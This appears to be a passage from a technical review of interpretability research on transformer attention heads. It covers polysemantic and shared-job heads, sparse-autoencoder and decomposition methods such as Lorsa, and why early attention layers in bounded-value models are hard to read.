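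Reuse may also be worth keeping because a model with one shared feature for royalty could apply it to word combinations it has never seen, while a model that builds royalty separately for each use might not. Perplexity and LAMBADA wouldn't reveal the difference, because neither is designed to test unfamiliar combinations. Oskin expects that losing this sharing could hurt generalization, or do more harm in a model with less spare capacity, but he has not yet tested either.

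## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared among heads

A feed-forward unit has one value and one output column, but an attention head can move dozens of numbers from one token to another. A head can therefore do unrelated jobs in different contexts, and several heads can do one job together. Even when a head has a single job, its attention pattern shows which tokens it attends to but not which features caused it to attend to them. Oskin's bounded heads leave the queries and keys unchanged, so they don't rule out any of these problems. Most of the evidence for these problems comes from ordinary transformers.

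### Three jobs on two heads

Suppose that two heads share three jobs:

- Job 1 is to attend from a name to an earlier mention of the same name.
- Job 2 is to attend from a surname to the first name before it.
- Job 3 is to attend from a closing bracket to its opening bracket.

Each head moves a single number. Head 1 takes part in jobs 1 and 3, head 2 takes part in jobs 2 and 3, and the number they pick up is always 1. When none of its jobs applies, a head attends to the first token of the text, where the number is 0. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the two outputs, a later layer can work out which job was done:

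$$\text{job 1: } \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) \qquad \text{job 2: } \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1) \qquad \text{job 3: } \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

| Jobs that apply | Outputs of heads 1 and 2 | Readings for jobs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Job 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Job 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Job 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Jobs 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The readings are correct when only one job applies. But if a surname appears for the second time, jobs 1 and 2 both apply, and the later layer wrongly reads a closing bracket. This arrangement works only if the jobs rarely coincide, as with the overlapping features in the background section.

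A job shared among heads is also hard to discover from a single head. A plot of head 1's attention shows two unrelated patterns and no sign that the bracket job also needs head 2. Removing head 1 changes the output for a bracket from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which the later layer reads as job 2. This experiment would show that head 1 matters for brackets, but not that it does only part of the job.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a toy model in which five jobs share two heads, a small case of attention superposition.

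Real heads can move more than one number. If head 1 could move two, it could use one for names and the other for brackets, and later layers could tell the jobs apart without help from head 2. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, which are easy to confuse. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, other neurons have to help distinguish them, which is superposition. A head writes in many directions, so it can be polysemantic without superposition, and finding a head with several jobs is not evidence that heads share jobs.

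### Years, split words and line breaks

Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear polysemantic head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that this head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, it also attended from the later part of a long word to the earlier part when the tokenizer had split the word, as from "ability" to "interpret". In years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", the head attended from "776" to "1".

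These three behaviours might look distinct to a human reader but be a single computation inside the head. To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. Their description of the head was still incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit their earlier analysis had not revealed.

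Another head in the same model may do only one job, although it is active in several tasks. Earlier work found that it helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions. It is also active in sentiment classification and dialogue, with entirely different features in each task. Its queries and keys form one continuous cloud, and it always copies content from a token that the model has marked as relevant. The features that mark relevance are nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

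Luger and colleagues think this head probably has one abstract job, but they aren't sure, because they have no description of that job precise enough to test on every example. How many jobs a head has can depend on how abstractly one describes them.

### The survey of GPT-2 small

The best-known estimate of how common polysemantic heads are comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. For each layer, they joined the averaged value vectors of its 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Every feature the autoencoder learned has a direction $d$ in this long vector, and the direction splits into 12 slices, one per head. The share of the feature that belongs to head $k$ is

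$$\frac{\lVert d_k \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

If the slice for one head has length 0.6, the slice for a second has length 0.2, and the rest are zero, the feature belongs 75 percent to the first head and 25 percent to the second.

For each head, the researchers looked at the ten features with the largest shares. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. They interpreted the other 130, about 90 percent of the total, as doing at least two different tasks.

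That is a strict test. Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80 percent of the features in random samples from each layer. If the unclear features were scattered at random across heads and a single one were enough to disqualify a head, all ten features would be clear in only about 11 percent of heads ($0.8^{10}$), even if every head had just one job. The actual share of candidates was 10 percent. This doesn't overturn their conclusion, because the features with the largest shares may be clearer than average, and they did see unrelated tasks when they inspected the heads. But it makes 90 percent a rough estimate. A head with one abstract job could also fail the test, because its features would look unrelated.

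Kissane and colleagues checked head 10.2 without using the autoencoder. The head's features had suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters (base64) that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in a web address. They built an artificial dataset for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 increased the loss the most on both datasets. This is good evidence that 10.2 has two jobs, but they ran this check on only one head.

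They also found that heads which seem to do the same job may be dividing it. An induction head helps a model continue repeated text. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier, then at the next "Harry" the head attends to "Potter" and raises its score. GPT-2 small has two such heads in layer 5, which looked redundant. On random repeated tokens, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the right token even when only one token matched. Head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 in that case and more than 0.7 when at least two tokens matched.

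The same difference appeared in real text. When Kissane and colleagues shortened longer matches to one token, head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

### Why a head attended to a token

An autoencoder on a layer's outputs describes what the heads wrote, but not why they attended where they did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the attention scores with features as well. They first use a sparse autoencoder to write the stream vector at each position as a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$, plus an error. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$ is then, leaving out the scaling and the terms for biases and errors,

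$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs account for most of the score.

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku whether it is true that a banana is yellow, some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana". If the question says "red", a different group of heads attends from "red" to "banana". A plot of attention shows only a link between a colour and a fruit. The feature pairs show that yellow with banana raises the scores in the first group and lowers them in the second, and that red with banana does the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as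 18 + 5 = 23, so this could be another case of one abstract job with several visible forms.

Luger and colleagues describe a more misleading pattern, in which the attended word itself doesn't reveal why the head attends to it. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attends strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The feature pairs show that an earlier head had written Zambian features into the stream at "a", and that the later head tends to connect a place with something from a different place. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

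This method also has limits. It explains the score of one position at a time, but the softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores of the others. A position with a score of 3 receives 73 percent of the attention if the only other position has a score of 2, and 27 percent if the other has a score of 4. A head could therefore prioritize one kind of token over another without any single pair of positions revealing it. Sometimes the largest contribution comes from the error, which has no interpretation.

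Some experiments suggest that many heads are involved in a single prediction. Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys in roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to stop the model from completing a second "Aunt" with "Sally". When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally take over when one stops attending.

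### Replacing twelve heads with thousands

To find jobs that several heads share, researchers need units of analysis that can span heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary work in *Progress on Attention* on multi-token transcoders, which learn features that move between token positions. Each feature uses its own weighted mix of the attention patterns of a layer's original heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

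Jermyn and colleagues call this moderate evidence for attention superposition. But a mix of patterns is always at least as flexible as a single one, so some advantage was likely anyway. The drop in interpretability is harder to explain by flexibility. They also found signs that jobs span layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

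He and colleagues go further and replace the whole attention layer with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It has thousands of very simple heads, and each one works as follows:

1. It computes queries, keys and attention weights $A_{ij}$ as an ordinary head does. Groups of 64 or 128 replacement heads use the same queries and keys.
2. It takes a single number from each position, $v_j = w_v \cdot x_j$, instead of a long value vector.
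3. It averages these numbers with the attention weights, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. If $z_i$ is among the largest in the layer at that position, the head adds $z_i w_o$ to the output. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Each replacement head therefore reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction. He and colleagues trained replacements for every layer of two models:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
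|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Replacement heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of queries and keys | 96 | 256 |
| Replacement heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the replacement layer and the original layer when both receive the same input. The replacement's attention patterns don't have to match those of the original heads. Simplifying the queries and keys didn't work, because the error rose sharply when they were shorter than the original ones or when there were fewer sets of them than original heads.

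A replacement head is easier to read than an ordinary one because we can calculate how much each earlier token contributed to its output. The contribution is the token's share of the attention multiplied by its number, so a token with 10 percent of the attention and a number of 5 contributes 0.5, and a token with 90 percent and a number of 0 contributes nothing. To measure how readable the heads are, He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain a head from its strongest examples, then use the explanation to predict the head's behaviour on other examples. On Pythia, they compared the results with those for features from attention-output autoencoders of the same size. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa was better in 6, worse in 3 and not clearly different in 15.

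The replacement heads include many familiar types, such as induction heads and heads that continue a sequence of numbers. In Llama, some take part in arithmetic. For "36+62=", three heads attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

He and colleagues then estimated how much each original head contributes to each replacement head in Pythia. They counted how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90 percent of a replacement head's output:

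| Original heads needed | Share of replacement heads |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

According to the paper's main text, about 25 percent of the learned units span several heads. That matches the share that need three or more heads, but by the paper's detailed count, half of the units need at least two. The count also depends on the threshold, since a unit that draws 85 percent of its output from one head counts as spanning two.

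In one example, heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia contribute almost equally to a replacement head that does induction only for the word "you".

### Singular directions inside a head

A simpler approach needs no new heads. Singular value decomposition can write any matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. Each $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of its part. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this decomposition to the query-key and output-value matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to its feed-forward layers. They then trained a mask between 0 and 1 for each part. The training keeps the model's predictions on a task close to the original predictions and penalises the total size of the masks, so parts that don't help with the task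 should drop out.

In one task, a sentence names two people, and the model has to complete it by naming the one who receives something from the other. After "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom handed a spoon to", for example, the right answer is "Anna". Keeping only about 9 percent of the model's parts reduced accuracy on this task from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task of choosing the right pronoun, keeping 3 percent gave an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the full model. The paper describes the effect of pruning as minimal, which is fair for pronouns but less so for a task about choosing a larger number, where the exact-match score was only 0.33.

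Head 9.6 helps to copy the right name in the first task. Ahmad and colleagues found three directions in it with different roles:

- Direction 1 responds to the first token of a text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any later token.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions, averaging +3.5 on words like "Mary" and −4.4 on words like "gave".
- Direction 28 responds to names, and often more strongly at the first mention. It gave "Kevin" 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

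They conclude that the head carries out several independent computations. That may be true, but two of these directions concern names, and a head that copies names would need to find those names. The two directions could be parts of one job, unlike the handling of years and line breaks by the head from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method also can't find superposition. It never produces more parts than a head has dimensions, and the parts have to be perpendicular. If a head handled 100 jobs through 64 overlapping directions, the decomposition would mix them. Since the method treats each head separately, it can't find a job that spans heads either.

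### Rank-one parts of the weights

Braun and colleagues also split each weight matrix into parts that read and write one direction, but allow more parts than the matrix has dimensions:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

The method chooses the parts by their effect on the model's predictions. Training looks for a decomposition in which the model needs few parts on any given token and the others can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. To enforce this, training searches for the combinations that damage the predictions most.

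In their four-layer model, they treat the query matrices of all six heads in a layer as one large matrix, and do the same for the keys, values and outputs. A single part can therefore act in every head at once. A head's attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts, much like the feature pairs of Kamath and colleagues. In the second attention layer, Braun and colleagues examined three kinds of attention:

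| Attention goes to | Query part | Key part | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | active on 97% of tokens | active on nearly all tokens | strongest in one head, present in most |
| Earlier punctuation and line breaks | the same query part | active on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation | nearly all, at different distances |
| An earlier "it" or "there" | active on verbs like "is" and "seems" | one for "it", another mainly for "there" | mainly one, with some help from another |

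In the first case, they removed each query part in turn. Only one removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and it did so across several heads, which means that one part controls a behaviour those heads share. The head that shows this behaviour most clearly gives only about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, so it also has other functions.

The heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be copies of each other. The parts of the residual stream they read from overlap about as little as random parts would, or less. A simple explanation is that one head can't carry all the information the model needs about the previous token, so several heads each carry some of it. Braun and colleagues consider their evidence for this weak.

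The "it" detector is crude and often connects a verb with an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

### Are these the model's units or the tool's?

A trained decomposition produces units of whatever form it allows, so its results may reflect the method more than the model. For example, Luger and colleagues point out that induction copies many different words and so needs many output directions. Any method whose units each write in one direction has to split it up. Lorsa has separate induction heads for "you", for last names, for abbreviations and for words after "and", and these may be better understood as one behaviour. The share of units that span several heads then depends partly on how the method divides the behaviour.

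The queries and keys in Lorsa raise a similar doubt. The sparse replacement left 12.4 percent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it kept the original queries and keys, and 11.3 percent when it learned its own from scratch. He et al. take this to mean that it learned something the original queries and keys did not contain. But the original layer's attention patterns are the ones that produce its output, so if the replacement does better with different patterns, it has probably adapted them to its own format.

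The way Lorsa is initialised might also influence the result. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes initialising Lorsa by assigning an equal number of replacement heads to each original head and starting them within the directions that head uses. If far fewer units spanned several heads after this initialisation, the original estimate would look like a product of the training method.

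Agreement between different methods is reassuring, but a check that doesn't use the decomposition, like removing head 10.2, is more convincing. He et al. point out that Lorsa rediscovers known heads and often finds the same features as sparse autoencoders. Both methods, though, look for a few active units that each write in one direction, and their errors are correlated. They could easily agree because they make the same assumptions.

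Braun and colleagues have a more direct answer to the worry about splitting. If their method split one real mechanism into many narrow parts, each for a few texts, and marked only one of them as needed at a time, the search for damaging combinations would switch the others back on. The output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction, so training would discourage the split. When they varied the number of available parts from half to four times that of their main decomposition, the number in use stayed about the same. In transcoders, which imitate feed-forward layers with sparse features, the number of features in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

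The protection is incomplete, because a longer search still finds combinations that ruin the model's predictions. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues doubt that a faithful decomposition should withstand every such attack, but they don't know exactly how robust it should be.

They also show how misleading a decomposition can be without this kind of test. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts on their own raised this to 0.895, so the six looked like a full explanation. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when the researchers switched on other, supposedly unnecessary parts in the most damaging way. The masks in *Beyond Components* did not have to pass such a test, so the few directions they keep may also leave out much of the computation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge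 having no formal reason to expect singular directions to match the model's real subroutines.

Whether ordinary language models use attention superposition depends on how strictly one defines it. Luger and colleagues look for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from several together, and they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. The induction unit for "you" doesn't qualify, because both heads behind it are recognisable induction heads. The previous-token behaviour that Braun and colleagues reported a day later doesn't qualify either, because it is plainly visible in one head. Attention to punctuation comes closer, because it forms a modest part of the pattern in nearly every head. It seems fairly well established that heads share work, but much less so that they pack it as tightly as in the two-head example.

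Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a head whose jobs are already known. A researcher could look for three sets of weights, one for the head's behaviour on years, one for split words and one for line breaks, then check whether together they reproduce the whole head. Because the three behaviours were identified by inspecting the head's attention, they would provide a test of a decomposition method that doesn't depend on the method itself.

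## Why early attention layers are hard to read

Oskin bounded attention values so that a person could read what a head moves, but this worked mainly in the deeper layers. In his most readable model, the one with the learned blend, 18 percent of the value channels in layers 0 to 5 are selective (usually near 0 or 1, but varying with the text), compared with 78 percent in layers 6 to 11. The same model's feed-forward layers become readable at much earlier layers. At least 82 percent of their operands are selective in layers 3 to 8, and the share dips only in the first two layers.

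Most of the unreadable channels are unreadable because their values hardly change. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin combined fully Boolean heads with two kinds of feed-forward layer. With an ordinary feed-forward layer, 27 to 32 percent of the value channels were constant when training used one of the two penalties, and 37 percent were constant when it used both. With a feed-forward layer that included set operations, 64 to 69 percent were constant, 30 to 35 percent were selective, and only about 1 percent were fuzzy. Hardly any of the selective channels were in the early layers, so nearly all the early channels must have been constant. The early channels make up half of all channels, so about a third of the deep ones must have been constant too.

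Oskin trained the later model with a variance floor, which penalises constant channels. That may be why 18 percent of its early channels pass the test, rather than almost none.

### Opaque or idle?

A channel that nobody can read may be opaque, meaning that it carries information in a form people can't interpret, or it may be idle and carry no information at all. If a channel has exactly the same value $c$ at every position, it is idle, because the attention weights add up to 1:

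$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,c = c$$

When a channel of an attention head has the same value at every position, the head passes on that value wherever it attends, and $W_O$ turns it into the same vector at every position. Replacing the channel with a fixed offset would not change any prediction. If all of a head's channels are like this, its attention pattern has no effect on the predictions, even if it looks sensible in a plot.

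A channel counts as constant whenever its variance is below 0.003, which allows a standard deviation of almost 0.055. The output matrix $W_O$ is unconstrained, so it can amplify this variation. If the channel's column in $W_O$ has length 20, its contribution to the stream has a standard deviation of about 1.1. A selective channel that is fully on for 10 percent of tokens has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it would need a column of length 3.7 to have the same effect. Variations can also add up across channels; if all 64 channels of a head varied together and wrote in the same direction, their combined standard deviation would be 3.5 before any amplification.

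Oskin measured the variance before the head averages over positions, so the result doesn't show how much variation reaches the residual stream. A head that attends to a single token passes on all of the variation, while one that spreads its attention evenly over 100 unrelated tokens reduces the standard deviation to a tenth.

An ablation could show whether the early channels are opaque or idle:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the mean of every constant channel in layers 0 to 5.
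2. Run it on new text with all these channels fixed at their means. Leave the selective channels, the queries, the keys and $W_O$ as they are.
3. Measure how much the loss rises.
4. For comparison, do the same with an equal number of selective channels.

The channels shouldn't be fixed at zero, because that would also remove the fixed offset that later layers were trained with, and the loss could rise even if the channels were idle. It also makes sense to fix them all together, since one weak channel may have little effect alone even if thousands have a large effect together. If the loss stays the same, the channels are idle and contain nothing to explain. If it rises substantially, they are opaque and the label "constant" is misleading. Oskin doesn't report this experiment in either paper.

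Early attention could still do a lot of computation even if every constant channel were idle. Layers 0 to 5 have 4,608 value channels, and about 830 of them (18 percent) are not constant.

### Early heads in ordinary models

Ordinary models use their early layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that removing the first layer does extreme damage, and that early heads give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. In the first few layers, attention also writes larger vectors than the feed-forward layers do. These findings are only indirect evidence that early attention matters, because removing a layer also removes its feed-forward part, and a large vector isn't necessarily useful.

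Other studies have identified what some attention heads do. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, and heads that attend to earlier pieces of the same word. According to *Information Flow Routes* (2024), the heads that join word pieces are in the lower layers and are among the most important there.

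Joining word pieces is necessary because the vocabulary doesn't contain every word. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", for example, and "iens" alone could also be the end of "Aliens". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed how the first attention layer of GPT-2 finds the missing piece. They worked from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. This is possible in the first layer because its input is just a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $b$ for the effect of the query bias, and leaving out the normalisation, the attention score splits into six terms:

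$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j$$

Two of these terms depend only on position. The last rises almost linearly with $j$, which favours recent tokens. The second oscillates but is also high for nearby tokens. Together they make the heads attend mostly to the tokens just before the current one.

The first term compares the two tokens. Of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, "sap" and "Al" score highest with "iens" in head 7. The highest-scoring tokens with "Jackson" include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues tested whether this term, in each head, ranks tokens by how often they precede the current one in OpenWebText. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it gives high scores to copies of the current token.

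This explains much about where the heads attend, but not what information they move. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain how the heads avoid joining tokens that are already complete words.

### A weak signal from one word piece to the next

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied what information early attention heads move. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and compared the model's late activations for the split word with those for the whole word. A high similarity means that the model has put the word back together. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity is 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

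"Error" and "poor" both end in the piece "or", so any difference at "or" has to come from the earlier piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "error" but replaced the second attention layer's output at "or" with its output from "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this change moved the result 53 percent of the way towards the other word. A similar replacement in ordinary two-word phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had about an eighth of the effect.

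For word pairs that share a first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, but replacing the feed-forward output closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the current piece.

Three heads account for most of the attention effect, and nearly all of it comes from their value vectors. Replacing their queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. This is the most important detail for Oskin's models, because if the early values in a bounded model really are constant, its early heads can't carry information this way.

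The signal from the three heads is also surprisingly faint, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the complete word (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward layer's output up from zero to its normal size, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95.

The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, but at different depths. Models with rotary encodings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as Oskin's do, needed five to ten, which could take up most of the first half of a 12-layer model, or more. However, the process finished within the first 30 percent of layers, which would be about four layers out of 12. Neither figure necessarily applies to Oskin's models,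 which are smaller than the ones tested.

### Early attention can be readable

Kissane and colleagues' sparse autoencoders, described in the previous section, work best at layer 0 of GPT-2 small, even though one would expect trouble there. The layer 0 autoencoder needed an average of only three active features per token. Setting the layer's output to zero raises the model's loss, and using the autoencoder's reconstruction instead removed 99 percent of that increase. Kissane and colleagues could interpret 97 percent of the 30 features they sampled.

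Averaging their figures over each half of the model gives the opposite of Oskin's depth pattern:

| | Layers 0 to 5 | Layers 6 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable features in GPT-2 small | 89% | 71% |
| Loss recovered by the autoencoders | 87% | 83% |
| Selective channels in Oskin's model | 18% | 78% |

GPT-2 small is almost the same size as Oskin's models and has the same number of layers, so early attention isn't inherently unreadable at this scale. However, the measures differ, because a person judged whether each autoencoder feature made sense, while a channel can count as selective without making sense. The early features were also mostly simple, such as a single token or a pair of tokens, which are easy to recognise.

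The comparison suggests that early attention is hard to read *through on–off channels*. An autoencoder can give many rare tokens a feature each, but an attention layer in Oskin's models has only 768 value channels.

### Does the feed-forward layer take over the early work?

Oskin's explanation is that the feed-forward layer with set operations takes over the simple, local work, so attention only needs to do something readable in the deeper layers. The best evidence is that the share of constant channels roughly doubled when he replaced the ordinary feed-forward layer. In his first design, he also found nearly all of the true two-input logic in layer 0, and that logic mostly separated kinds of token.

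But the same depth pattern appears in models without set operations in the feed-forward layer. In all the designs where Oskin bounded only the attention values, the share of selective channels rises with depth and reaches 70 to 95 percent in the deepest layers. The division of labour can therefore explain, at most, why *more* of the early channels are constant in the combined models.

The feed-forward layer can take over only some of the work of early attention, because a set-operation unit has access to only one position. It can't distinguish "iens" after "sap" from "iens" after "Al" unless attention has already moved that information. The quantifiers carry information forward over short distances, so they are probably the most plausible replacement for early heads in *Legible-by-Construction*.

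In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, however, Oskin describes a feed-forward layer with set operations and no quantifiers. Before he added the variance floor, only 20 to 27 percent of the attention operands in that design were selective. That share is no higher than in the models with quantifiers, although the comparison is rough because he scored operands in one paper and their products in the other. Training two models that differ only in whether they have quantifiers would be a much better test.

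Two other results from that paper fit poorly with the hypothesis. When Oskin applied the floor only to the feed-forward layers, attention became more selective too. We might have expected the opposite if readable feed-forward units displaced attention. He also found no usable set-operation unit to edit in layers 1, 2 and 4 of the model with the learned blend, because the units' products almost never rose high enough. If these layers do the early work, they must do it through the GELU part of the blend or through very weak products.

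None of this rules out a division of labour, since a layer can do useful work without being readable. But it suggests the hypothesis is a partial explanation, and Oskin has yet to test it directly.

### Rare pieces, graded signals and the cutoff

A simpler explanation is that early heads move information about individual word pieces, which the selective score handles badly. The score counts a detector for anything rare as constant, and most word pieces are rare. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the average token makes up 0.002 percent of text, but a channel must be on for about 0.3 percent to pass. A channel that is on only for "sap" would almost certainly fail.

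This might be part of why early heads seem to deal mainly with punctuation and common words. When Oskin traced the prediction of "worst", the contributing layer-0 heads responded to "of", "to" or a line break, and promoted commas and function words. These heads are real, but such tokens are also the easiest to notice.

A high score is possible despite rarity. Sixteen on–off channels have 65,536 possible combinations, enough to give every token in the vocabulary its own code. Each channel could be on for half of all tokens and would easily count as selective, but it would be polysemantic because it would respond to thousands of unrelated word pieces. The score would then be high, but the channels would be no easier to read.

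Early signals may also be dense, meaning that they are present to some degree on most tokens. Oskin cites evidence that many genuine features are dense and don't correspond to any word. Such a signal is awkward for an on–off channel, and the logit lens won't reveal it either. Position is an easy example to work through, although a real model may encode it differently. Suppose one channel rises evenly from the start of a text to the end, and another does the same over a smaller range:

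| Range of the channel | Variance | Share of values near 0 or 1 | Average crispness penalty | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 20% | 0.167 | fuzzy |
| 0 to 0.18 | 0.0027 | 56% | 0.079 | constant |

Both channels carry the same information. If the output weights for the second are 5.6 times larger, later layers receive the same signal from either channel, apart from a possible fixed offset. But the second channel incurs less than half the crispness penalty, so that penalty favors it during training, as does the sparsity penalty.

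Only about 1 percent of the channels in Oskin's combined models were fuzzy. Dense signals that use the full range from 0 to 1 would have shown up as fuzzy, so if the early layers contain many dense signals, these must be compressed into a narrow range. The faint, graded signal in Llama 2 makes this plausible, but that model has ordinary values and no penalties. The ablation described above would test this directly.

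The cutoff alone is unlikely to explain the whole depth pattern. The selective count fluctuates during training, but those fluctuations are unlikely to produce a 60-point difference that recurs across designs. A systematic effect is more likely. For instance, early channels may tend to have lower variance because they respond to rarer things. Repeating the count with cutoffs of 0.001 and 0.0003 would show how far the early layers are from passing.

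Nor can the rarity of conjunctions be the main cause, because selectivity also rises with depth in membership heads, which have no products.

### Would a larger model be different?

Oskin suspects that some of the pattern comes from the size of his models. On harder prompts, attention seemed to contribute little, and the clearest explanations were for confident predictions that depended mostly on the feed-forward layers. A larger model might use attention more and have more to interpret in its early layers, but he hasn't trained bounded models with a billion parameters or more to test this.

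Size is probably not the main reason, since GPT-2 small is nearly the same size and joins word pieces in its first layer, yet has readable early features. It's more likely that a small model with bounded values has to save capacity in places where an ordinary small model doesn't. Oskin leaves open whether to add a special constraint for early attention or accept that the first few layers will stay opaque.

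### Keeping tokens and context apart

Another way to make values readable is to stop the heads from learning them. In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the residual stream in two. The token stream holds the original token embeddings and never changes. The context stream starts at zero and collects everything that attention and the feed-forward layers write. The model adds the two streams to make its final prediction, so Kerce and Fox call the design late fusion.

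The queries, keys and feed-forward layers read the sum of both streams, but the values come only from the token stream. In the main model, each head moves a fixed slice of the original embedding without transforming it, so even in layer 0 you can tell what a head moves if you know where it attends. It can still be unclear why the head attends there, because the queries and keys depend on the mixed context. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes a closely related design in which attention alone updates the token stream and the feed-forward layers alone update the context stream. It also has a variant with a frozen token stream.

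Kerce and Fox trained models with six layers of six heads on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They compared pairs of texts such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and the same text with the two nouns swapped. For each head, they measured how much its attention from the pronoun to a noun depended on whether that noun came first or last. They counted a head as position-dependent if the difference was above 0.075:

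| Layers | Late fusion | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 heads | 2 heads |
| 2 and 3 | 2 heads | 0 heads |
| 4 and 5 | 5 heads | 1 head |

The paper concludes that a standard transformer mixes position with meaning almost immediately, so that position is no longer separately visible after the first layers, while late fusion preserves it until the end. Its evidence is a maximum score of 0.276 in the late-fusion model against 0.058 in the standard one, but these figures cover only the last layer. The standard model has a head that scores 0.19 in layer 1 and another that scores 0.12 in layer 4, so position hasn't disappeared from its later layers. In the late-fusion model, the highest score in layers 0 to 2 was 0.03.

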